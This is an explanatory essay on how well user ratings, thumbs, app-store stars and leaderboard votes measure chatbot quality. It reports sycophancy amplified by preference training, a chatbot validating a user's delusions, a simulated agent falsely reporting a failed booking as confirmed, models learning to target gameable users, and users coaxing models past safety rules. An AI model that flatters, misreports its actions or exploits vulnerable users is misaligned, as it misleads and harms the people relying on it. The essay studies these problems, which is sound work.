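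The study by Massenon and colleagues is a poor guide to how common hallucinations are. They estimate that 1.75% of the reviews their keywords flagged describe hallucinations, but they divided the 350 confirmed reports by all 20,000 flagged reviews, although they had read only 1,000. Among those 1,000, the share was 35%. They also state that 65% of the algorithm's picks were correct, which doesn't match 350 out of 1,000.

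The list of fault types is more useful than the percentages. Massenon and colleagues suggest that developers use it to write tests, such as prompts designed to make a chatbot invent a source or abandon its assigned role. Even an atypical or incorrect complaint is useful for this purpose if it gives the developer something to check.

### An early experiment with users' behaviour

In 2023, Robert Irvine and colleagues extended the argument for user judgment by using that judgment to choose a chatbot's replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes their tests on Chai, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Chai's scoring model relied mainly on what users did after a reply, unlike Meta's later model, which relied on "love" reactions.

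The chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open model that is tiny by today's standards, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The scoring model chose each reply from four drafts, and the researchers trained it on past replies that they labelled automatically. One set of labels marked a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. This meant they didn't have to pay people to rank tens of thousands of replies by hand. Each tenfold increase in the scoring model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

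In a 30-day A/B test, the researchers gave separate groups of new users three versions of the scorer and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none:

| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

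The retention figures are relative, and each is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points. If 10 in 100 users of the plain chatbot had come back on day 30, a 30% gain would mean 13 in 100. The paper doesn't give the actual rates. Its abstract reports that conversations grew by up to 70%, but the largest gain in the main text is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. Some results are still written as "X%", so the paper reads like an unfinished draft.

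Retention did not rise in proportion to conversation length. The scorer that avoided replies people rejected barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention about twice as much as the one trained to keep people talking. A rejected reply is closer to a judgment of quality than a long conversation is, so this supports the idea that users' verdicts contain useful information.

Star ratings helped much less. Users gave the top score, four stars, to 84% of the replies they rated, which left the scorer little to learn from. A scorer trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, too little to distinguish from no effect, while one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding the best ones, which fits OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

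Irvine and colleagues considered engagement the critical property of a social chatbot and measured only that. They didn't check whether the replies were true, whether users felt better or lonelier after a month, or whether people spent more time on the app than they wanted to. Accuracy matters little when a chatbot is playing a pirate, but it matters more when the chatbot is playing a mentor whose advice the user follows.

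### When complaints catch a fault

Defenders of user judgment can also point to April 2025, when public complaints exposed a fault that had passed OpenAI's tests. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because it promised to let volunteers try some future updates and give direct feedback before launch.

Users had also approved that update in the A/B test, so the episode supports some kinds of user judgment more than others. Many of the people who complained were reading other people's conversations. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A stranger who sees the screenshot has no reason to feel flattered and can judge that answer more coolly than someone who hopes to open a cafe and may enjoy hearing it.

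A complaint also requires a user to notice the fault, mind it and report it. Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 wrong answers. Users recognize 500 of the first chatbot's errors because they are absurd, but only 50 of the second's because they sound plausible. If one in ten people who notice an error complains, the first chatbot gets 50 complaints and the second gets five. Judged by complaints, the second looks ten times better, though it is wrong just as often and its errors are more likely to mislead. The examples Massenon and colleagues give are mostly absurd errors, such as a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England and an avatar with three hands.

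People are also unlikely to report a fault they enjoy, and they may protest when a company removes it, as some did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Turley hadn't expected the backlash, and it changed how OpenAI plans to retire models, according to the introduction to an interview with him, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. OpenAI could not tell from the number of complaints how many users missed the old model's warmth and how many missed being agreed with.

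The most serious errors may produce no complaints while they are happening. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how ChatGPT convinced a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. As long as he believed the chatbot, he had no reason to give it a bad review.

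## The case against treating approval as quality

The false claim that misled the recruiter in Toronto was also the one he most wanted to hear. Critics of user ratings argue that, as in his case, what users approve of differs in predictable ways from what benefits them. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a consistent bias, so a company that uses ratings to choose or train its models will end up with models that reflect it.

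### Four reasons approval misleads

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why people reward answers that don't serve them.

People like validation. If someone asks whether their angry resignation letter sounds professional, a chatbot that calls it "firm and dignified" will probably please them more than one that points out the insult in the second paragraph. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, Goedecke quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the early days of chatbot memory. The developers planned to let people see the chatbot's profiles of them, but hid the profiles because users were so offended by entries like "Has narcissistic tendencies". The users may have been right to object, since a chatbot can't diagnose narcissism from a few chats, but they would probably have objected to an accurate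 entry too.

People also rate answers before seeing the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, describes about 50 cases in which users sent partners, relatives or exes messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached. Many immediately regretted it. Users who delegate messages this way often accept a draft with a word such as "perfect", so a rating given before sending would probably have been favourable.

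Asking for the rating later would help only some of these people. In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts that the chatbot had validated. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most kept believing them.

Users often can't see what the system did. Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight, the booking fails, and it replies that the seat is confirmed. The user gives a thumbs-up and discovers the problem at the airport. Williams and colleagues simulated this situation. Choosing more careful raters wouldn't solve the problem, because even an expert couldn't tell from the reply alone that the booking had failed.

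Finally, some users deliberately steer the chatbot towards harm. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can reward every answer that goes a little further and mark down every refusal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found milder signs of this in two collections of real conversations, where they studied written reactions such as "Great job!" rather than clicks. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. In one collection, many of the users who gave praise were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules.

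Those users were probably trying to influence their current conversation, but a developer who trained on their praise would still reward the rule-breaking. The evidence is rough because the researchers used a language model to find the praise. In their harder test, it matched human labels only 55% of the time when sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback.

A hidden booking error can fool any customer, but perhaps only a few people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues call people "gameable" if a chatbot can win their approval by harmful means. A few gameable users barely change an average rating, but in training experiments with simulated users, models learned to single them out.

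### When a rating ranks versions correctly

A simple model shows how ratings can work well for years and then fail. Suppose that a version's rating $R$ is the sum of its value to the user, $V$, and the boost it gets from flattery, $F$:

$$R = V + F$$

A company has four versions to choose from:

| Version | Value (V) | Flattery (F) | Rating (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 |
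| C | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The rating puts A, B and C in the right order because they flatter users equally. D is no more useful than A, yet it gets the highest rating. It is 2 points less valuable than C but 4 points more flattering. The worse of two versions gets the higher rating whenever its extra flattery exceeds its shortfall in value.

Ratings can therefore rank ordinary versions well and still fail when versions also differ in how much they flatter users. If the company had checked its ratings of A, B and C against a more expensive measure of value, such as grading by experts, it would have found a correlation of 1. With D included, the correlation falls to about −0.05. The ratings' good record on past versions is thus weak evidence that they will be accurate for a new one, especially if the company has changed something that affects flattery, as OpenAI did in April 2025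 when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training.

Training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. Goedecke points out that a thumbs-up rewards useful behaviour, such as accuracy, along with unnecessary behaviour, such as flattery and rhetorical tricks. Praise is easier to add than accuracy, so a developer who trains for higher ratings may well get more flattery first.

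Defenders of ratings can reply that people enjoy praise, so some of $F$ belongs in $V$. That is fair only when the user wants praise for its own sake. One way to check is to ask whether the user would still value the praise after learning that the chatbot praises everyone.

The model is also too simple. In it, more flattery always raises the rating, but crude flattery can irritate people, as it did in April 2025.

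*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a measure that failed when developers pushed it too far. The team built 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters, and used scoring models based on human preferences to compare each version with the last. For successful versions, the scorer trained on users' conversations typically rated the new version higher 50–65% of the time. For version 12 the figure was 70.7%, the highest of all, but in the A/B test one of the two engagement measures fell by 2.9% and the other hardly moved. Version 12 also used emojis heavily. The team now treats a figure above 65% as a warning. Because the team checked the scores against engagement, the case is evidence that a scorer can fail to predict users' behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the scores or engagement matched users' interests.

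### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a preference model's scores.

They consider prompts that signal a false belief, such as "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" Each answer either endorses the belief or corrects it. Training favours high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In an idealised form, it multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model endorsed the belief with probability $p$ before training, its new probability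 $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{M_{\text{endorse}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}$$

$M_{\text{endorse}}$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original model's endorsing answers, and $M_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its corrections. Training makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when $M_{\text{endorse}}$ is larger than $M_{\text{correct}}$.

For example, suppose a chatbot endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. Training raises the share of endorsements to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and to 83% at $\beta = 3$. In this idealised example, a chatbot that never endorsed the belief would stay at zero, because training only reweights answers it could already give.

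Under light training, where $\beta$ is small, sycophancy grows if endorsements have a higher average score than corrections. The scores come from human choices, and Shapira and colleagues prove that endorsements have the higher average score exactly when raters comparing an endorsement with a correction favour the endorsement on average, measured in log-odds. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative, so near-unanimous choices count for much more than narrow ones.

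Training on ratings therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, even when raters prefer endorsements most of the time. Suppose a model has one way to correct a false belief about a medicine and ten equally likely ways to endorse it. Raters choose each of nine endorsements over the correction 60% of the time. The tenth recommends a lethal dose, and they reject it 999 times in 1,000. Raters prefer the endorsement in 54% of all the comparisons, but the average log-odds that they prefer it are about −0.33, so light training makes the model slightly less sycophantic.

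Stronger training reverses the result. It almost eliminates the lethal answer, and the nine mildly popular endorsements become more likely relative to the correction. If the model initially endorsed the belief 20% of the time, it does so 25% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 43% at $\beta = 3$. A developer could see sycophancy fall in a trial run with light training and rise in the full run.

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a preference model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also assume that raters' choices fit the standard preference formula, although the link between raters' lean and the scores still holds if the lean is large compared with the errors in that fit. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem identifies a mechanism but doesn't predict how sycophantic a particular chatbot will become.

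The researchers added a user's mistaken view to factual questions to test how often preference models favour answers that endorse the mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available preference models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

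Users' thumbs ratings may be riskier to train on than the choices of paid raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief is likely to favour an answer that shares it. They didn't test this conjecture, but it resembles John Schulman's explanation of sycophancy.

### Is a thumbs-down more reliable?

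A middle view holds that a thumbs-down is better evidence than a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down usually marks a fault, as OpenAI found, but users may give a thumbs-up to a good answer, a flattering one, or one whose errors they haven't noticed.

Users' messages to chatbots give this view some support. For *WildFeedback* (2024), expert annotators recorded why users seemed satisfied or dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction mostly concerned factual errors or answers that needed revision, while satisfaction took more varied forms, including thanks, praise and signs of progress. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that about 7% of messages to a programmers' chat tool were negative and only 1% were positive. A complaint is more likely than praise to get the programmer a better answer.

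People might also complain because a chatbot properly refused a request. Liu and colleagues found little sign of this. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as before praise.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) gives a philosophical argument for learning from faults. Karl Popper observed that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirmations can prove it. Cheng similarly thinks people can settle what is wrong with an answer more reliably than which of two answers is better. An invented citation is wrong for every reader, but the best length for an explanation depends on who is reading. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by listing faults.

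This argument supports learning from faults that someone has checked, but a thumbs-down is only a user's reaction. One person may click it because an answer is too long and another because it is too short, so thumbs-downs can contradict each other just as preferences can.

Approval is a less reliable guide to quality when the correct answer is unwelcome. Suppose someone asks how to appeal a parking fine after the deadline. One chatbot correctly replies that it is too late and gets a thumbs-down, while another invents a late-appeal form and gets a thumbs-up because the user hasn't yet tried to find it. In the model $R = V + F$, bad news has a negative $F$. We can't tell from a thumbs-down alone whether the answer was useless (low $V$) or merely disappointing (negative $F$).

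People can also dislike a correct answer because of how a chatbot delivers it. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), one participant said that a blunt chatbot made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". A thumbs-down for that answer would be useful if the developer changed the tone and kept the advice.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives an idea of how common such cases are. It describes an AI tool that comments on research papers, whose users, probably researchers, could like or dislike each comment. They disliked 283, and a language model sorted these by the likely reason:

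| Likely reason for the thumbs-down | Share |
|---|---|
| The comment reported a problem that didn't exist | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The problem was trivial | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded unreasonable detail | 15.2% |
| The tool had misread the file | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 0.4% |

About 77% of the thumbs-downs therefore marked a fault of some kind, which is consistent with OpenAI's "usually". More than a fifth went to correct comments, although the researchers' manual checks suggested that some of these comments were minor. People may be unusually defensive when rating reviews of their own work, so the share of thumbs-downs given to correct responses could be lower for everyday requests.

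The study doesn't show that thumbs-downs are more reliable than thumbs-ups, because the researchers didn't sort the 407 comments that users liked. They also didn't sort the far larger number that received no vote. If 77% of all the tool's comments were faulty, a comment with a thumbs-down would be no more likely to be faulty than the tool's comments in general.

Some serious faults may never receive a thumbs-down. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) examined how people would report various problems. Participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful answers, but when an answer seemed potentially harmful, some looked instead for a reporting option or a customer support link, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A company that relies on thumbs-downs alone could therefore miss some of the most important complaints.

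Counting thumbs-downs can also favour a flattering version of a product, even if most of them mark real faults. Suppose a candid version gets 40 thumbs-downs for faults and 12 for unwelcome truths. Given the same prompts, a flattering version gets 45 for faults and none for unwelcome truths, because it avoids telling them. The flattering version has more reported faults but fewer thumbs-downs in total, 45 against 52. A developer who reads the complaints can discover that 12 of them were about correct answers, but one who only counts them will launch the flattering version.

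## Whose opinion do store ratings and thumbs record?

The people who rate a chatbot choose to do so, rather than being selected by a pollster. If they differ from the users who don't rate it, a company that counts thumbs or stars learns what a small and unusual group thinks.

### The few who click

Most answers never get a thumb. In *Reading Between the Lines*, 372 users had about 6,300 conversations with a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks. They gave a thumb to about 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of the conversations contained one.

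Thumbs were more common on the public chatbot described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), where 31% of users gave at least one and 19% of conversations contained one. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so about 54% of the thumbs were up.

Crowdworkers also judged a sample of about 6,200 messages that had received no thumb and rated 82.5% of them good. The crowdworkers may have been more lenient than users, but the gap suggests that users were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. A developer who took 54% as the share of good answers would probably have thought the chatbot much worse than it was.

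Some of the people clicking weren't ordinary customers either. The researchers classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because they contained so many flagged messages.

Users who don't submit feedback aren't necessarily satisfied. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 people and asked about the feedback buttons in chatbots. Of the reasons people gave for not submitting feedback, 34.6% were that they hadn't known about the option.

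If users rate 0.6% of answers and three quarters of those ratings are thumbs up, the share of all answers that users liked could in principle be anywhere from 0.45% to 99.85%, because nobody knows what users thought of the other 99.4%. To narrow that range, a company has to assume something about the people who didn't rate. The easiest assumption is that they feel the same as those who did, but that is in doubt.

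An A/B test puts similar people in both groups, but the people who click may still differ. Suppose 10,000 users try each of two versions, and 7,000 in each group are satisfied. With the old version, 2% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users click, which gives 140 thumbs-up, 60 thumbs-down and a positivity rate of 70%. The new version is chattier, and 4% of its satisfied users click, while the figure for dissatisfied users stays at 2%. It gets 280 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, a rate of 82%, although no more people are satisfied than before. The company could notice the change in clicking by checking the total number of thumbs, which rose from 200 to 340.

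### Why very high and very low scores pile up

People with strong feelings about a product are more likely to review it, so scores collect at five stars and, to a lesser extent, at one. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) analysed more than 280 million reviews from 25 websites, including Amazon, Yelp and Expedia. On a five-star scale, they called a site's ratings polar if more than 40% were one or five stars, the share expected if people used all five scores equally. More than two thirds of the sites had polar ratings, and almost all leaned towards praise.

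Much of the skew toward extreme ratings came from people choosing what to review. On Yelp, people who seldom wrote reviews gave one or five stars 57% of the time, while frequent reviewers of the same restaurants did so 36% of the time. The researchers then ran an experiment with about 300 students. Four stars was the most common rating among students who had to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read. Students who reviewed whichever restaurant or book they were most likely to write about gave more extreme scores.

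This can distort an average. Of 1,000 users, say 300 would give a chatbot five stars, 600 three and 100 one, for an average of 3.4. If 10% of the people with strong feelings leave a rating but only 1% of those in the middle do, the store receives 30 fives, six threes and ten ones. The average rises to 3.9, and the three-star opinion held by most users accounts for only six of the 46 ratings.

Ratings also leave out people who never install the app, such as those who hate the idea of an AI companion. This matters little to a buyer who likes the idea, since they resemble the people who did install it, but it matters more to a company that reads a high rating as evidence that the general public would like the app.

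The rating prompts in Apple's and Google's stores probably reduce the pile-up of extreme ratings, because they reach people who would not otherwise write a review. But developers can time the prompts for when users are happiest, which may make the average too favourable.

Selection also seems to weaken the link between ratings and expert opinion. For the 150 top films released in the United States in 2017, Schoenmueller and her colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between critics' scores and users' ratings on IMDb, a film website, but only 0.37 on Amazon. IMDb's reviewers had written an average of 367 reviews each, compared with four for Amazon's. The two sites differ in other ways, but even within IMDb, users agreed more closely with critics about films whose reviewers had written more reviews.

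App stores presumably resemble Amazon more than IMDb, since few people review hundreds of apps. Films are also an easy case because critics and audiences see the same film. But a person who rates a mental-health chatbot has seen only its replies to their own messages. A clinician would also want to know how it answers someone in crisis, which most users never learn.

Surveying people who didn't volunteer a rating can help. The researchers had 146 people rate popular songs and compared the results with Amazon's ratings. The survey averages explained 17% of the variation in the songs' Amazon sales ranks, while Amazon's average ratings explained 0.4%. Columbia Business School reported that the researchers advise shoppers to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the average. For a chatbot, that number is a reasonable guide to popularity, but not to whether the answers are true.

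### Old ratings outvote new ones

If an app has 1,000,000 ratings averaging 4.8 and receives 20,000 new ones averaging 2.0, its lifetime average becomes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 4.8 + 20{,}000 \times 2.0}{1{,}020{,}000} \approx 4.745$$

New users are furious, but the rating on a store that shows one decimal place falls from 4.8 to 4.7. It would take 120,000 ratings like theirs to bring the average down to 4.5. Google reduces this problem by giving recent ratings more weight, but it remains on Apple's store unless the developer resets the rating.

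A blogger, Neelagiri65, in *The App Store's silent giants*, tried to measure the gap between old and new opinions for the most-rated productivity apps on Apple's US store. These are some of the results:

| App | Lifetime average | Average of recent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.8 | 4.18 |
| Grok | 4.9 | 3.77 |
| Google Gemini | 4.7 | 3.65 |
| Perplexity | 4.8 | 3.60 |
| Claude | 4.7 | 3.06 |
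| Gmail | 4.7 | 2.40 |
| Microsoft Authenticator | 4.7 | 2.18 |

The lifetime column includes everyone who ever tapped a star, while the recent column includes only people who wrote a review, often because something had gone wrong. Claude's lower recent rating therefore doesn't show that users have turned against it. Neelagiri65 acknowledges that the data can't separate this bias from a real decline. The largest gaps in the table belong to Gmail and an app for logging in, which suggests that much of the difference comes from who writes reviews. Detecting a real decline would require comparing recent written reviews with older written reviews of the same app.

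### Raters become harder to please

Even that comparison could mislead, because people's standards change. AlMulla and colleagues thought that users of generative AI apps had become more demanding between 2022 and 2024, but the apps may have changed too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested the idea on models that stayed the same.

The researchers analysed about 1.26 million votes from LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where visitors comparing two answers can pick one, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

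A change in who votes can't fully explain this. Among 24,508 voters the researchers followed for at least a month, the share rose by about 1.9 percentage points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people in one household or office. Prompts may also have become harder. The increase persisted when the researchers controlled for each prompt's labeled difficulty, but they couldn't read the prompts themselves.

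The most likely explanation is that people had become used to better models. A chatbot's ratings may therefore fall because it got worse, or because it stayed the same while its rivals improved. Choices between two answers were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of clear wins showed no trend, even as voters became more likely to reject both answers.

### One star for the company

Star ratings can swing sharply for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a chatbot's answers. One-star reviews of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI's deal with the Department of War. The surge was good evidence that some people objected strongly to the company's conduct, which might matter to buyers who share the objection. But it didn't help anyone judge how well ChatGPT summarises contracts, since the deal presumably didn't change that.

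We also can't tell from the surge how many users objected, because a few protesters can multiply a small daily count. If ChatGPT normally received 100 one-star reviews a day, the 775% rise that Sensor Tower reported would mean 875 on the Saturday and, after the count doubled, 1,750 on the Sunday. Added to a million ratings averaging 4.8, those reviews would lower the average only to 4.79, so a protest that looks enormous as a percentage increase can barely change the lifetime average.

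Reading the reviews helps separate protests from complaints about quality only when reviewers explain their ratings. A one-star rating with no text looks the same whether it came from a protester or from a user who received a wrong answer.

### Bought reviews

Some reviewers may never have used the app. *Apple App store and Google Play hit by wave of fake reviews* (Cheek, 9 March 2023) describes how the British consumer organisation Which? posed as a developer in Facebook groups, where people offered it reviews for as little as £1.70 each. The organisation used those groups and the websites of review brokers to list apps that had bought reviews, then compared more than 18,000 of these apps' reviews with reviews of well-known apps.

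Which?'s *Apple App store and Google Play flooded with fake reviews* describes several warning signs that an app has bought reviews. One dating app that had done so got five stars in 60.5% of its reviews, compared with 9.7% for Tinder. Its five-star reviews averaged fewer than 20 characters, while Tinder's averaged nearly 150. Apps that had paid for reviews received favourable ones in bursts lasting a few days, followed by weeks or months with hardly any.

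Which? built these signs into a model and applied it to 900,000 reviews of the top 100 games and the top 100 health and fitness apps in each store. It found suspicious reviews for 25% of the health apps and 22% of the games on Google Play, and for 17% of the health apps and 15% of the games on Apple's store. A suspicious pattern doesn't prove that anyone paid for the reviews.

The method would probably raise more false alarms for AI apps. Many of the short, generic reviews that AlMulla and colleagues discarded were presumably genuine. A chatbot that suddenly becomes famous may also attract a burst of short, enthusiastic reviews that nobody paid for.

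Fake ratings matter most for apps with few ratings. An app with 200 ratings averaging 3.5 needs 400 false five-star ratings to reach 4.5, which would cost £680 at the lowest price Which? was quoted. An app with a million ratings and the same average would need two million, at a cost of £3.4 million. Fakes are therefore a bigger concern for a buyer choosing an obscure companion app than for one choosing ChatGPT.

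Apple told Which? that submitting fraudulent reviews violates its licence agreement and that it may remove the apps of developers who cheat. In 2021 it blocked more than 94 million reviews and 170 million ratings for failing its moderation standards. These figures don't measure how many fakes it misses. Google declined to comment on the findings unless it could see all the underlying research.

Which? also campaigned for a change in UK law. Its *Facebook still infiltrated by soon to be illegal fake review factories* described 14 groups that traded reviews for Amazon, Google and Trustpilot. The groups had more than 62,000 members between them, despite several earlier interventions by the UK's competition regulator. The article appeared shortly before the government was due to publish a bill against trading in fake reviews, with potentially huge fines.

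### How to climb a voting leaderboard

LM Arena turns its visitors' votes into a public ranking. It scores models with essentially the same formula that preference models use, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The models are unnamed, so voters can't easily punish a company they dislike, but a company can still raise its rank without building a more capable model.

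One way is to enter many times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions on the site and published a score only for the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten.

Every score includes some luck because it depends on a limited number of votes, so the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The site, now called Arena, replied that the copies' margins of error overlapped. That is a fair point, but readers who look only at the ranking don't see those margins.

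The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect. If the standard deviation due to luck is 10 points per score, which is roughly what the identical copies' margins of error imply, the best of 27 copies will score about 20 points too high on average. With four times as many votes, the excess falls to about 10 points. Consistent with this, Arena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

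The simulation by Singh and colleagues produced far larger gains, although their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores. Its technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation combines luck with real differences between versions, and that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

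Arena is more convincing about luck, because fresh votes gradually remove its effect. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published in September, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Fresh votes don't help when a version pleases voters more but is no more accurate or useful, because new voters will like it for the same reasons. Simon Willison also complained that Arena's first response skipped the point he found most interesting. He argued that the site encourages companies to game it by letting them keep their other scores private.

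Neither side is neutral, since several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena is defending its own site. Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that Arena helped Cohere test nine.

Meta's Llama 4 shows how a company can win votes with a version the public doesn't get. An experimental version reached second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

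Willison quoted a speaker from Meta who said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top. The speaker also thought that leaderboards like Arena's often reflect uses that are "not actually what any normal person does in your product". Meta had an interest in playing down a ranking in which its public model did worse, but the doubt is reasonable because people who visit a website to compare chatbots may well want different things from people who use one for work.

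Companies can also train models on prompts like those Arena's visitors write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI judge scores that test, so the gain might be smaller with human voters.

Presentation also affects ratings. When Arena adjusted its ranking for answer length and formatting, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted for emoji and positive tone, which lowered the experimental Llama 4. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard has shown a style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

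It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like LM Arena. After accounting for which model wrote each answer, they found that an answer had 11% higher odds of winning if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 17% higher odds if its vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied. Between two evenly matched models, such answers would win about 53% and 54% of votes.

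These advantages are small, but many models' scores are so close that adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. One model that used a lot of formatting fell 48 places. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside tests and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. Bold text can help a reader find the answer, and a longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for style may also remove some real differences in quality. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

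Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Two people picking between two answers at random would disagree about half the time, so this result would make the votes nearly worthless, and Surge has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Random votes, though, would not have produced the steady preferences that Chen and colleagues found between unchanged models. Voters respond consistently to something, but the votes alone don't show how much of it is accuracy and how much is polish.

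## Do people give higher ratings to flattering or harmful answers?

Whether people give higher ratings to flattering answers depends on the subject. They usually prefer a well-explained correction over a false claim about the world, but they give somewhat higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel. Nobody had labelled which answers on LM Arena were flattering, so some researchers have written flattering answers themselves and asked people to judge them, while others have searched real conversations for harmful patterns and checked how users rated those conversations.

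### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five chatbots of the time were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer and asked "Are you sure?" Developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers wanted to know whether the feedback had caused the sycophancy.

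"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user would be preferred over an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time.

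The researchers then compared truthful replies with flattering ones. For each of 266 misconceptions, some of them from a podcast about health myths, they prepared three replies to a user who believed it: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing endorsement of the mistake. To make the endorsement as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

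The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the endorsement over the bare correction 95% of the time, but the false endorsement was highly polished and the correction was terse. The explained correction usually beat the endorsement, although the endorsement still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. These were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so the preference model may have chosen some endorsements because of the same error.

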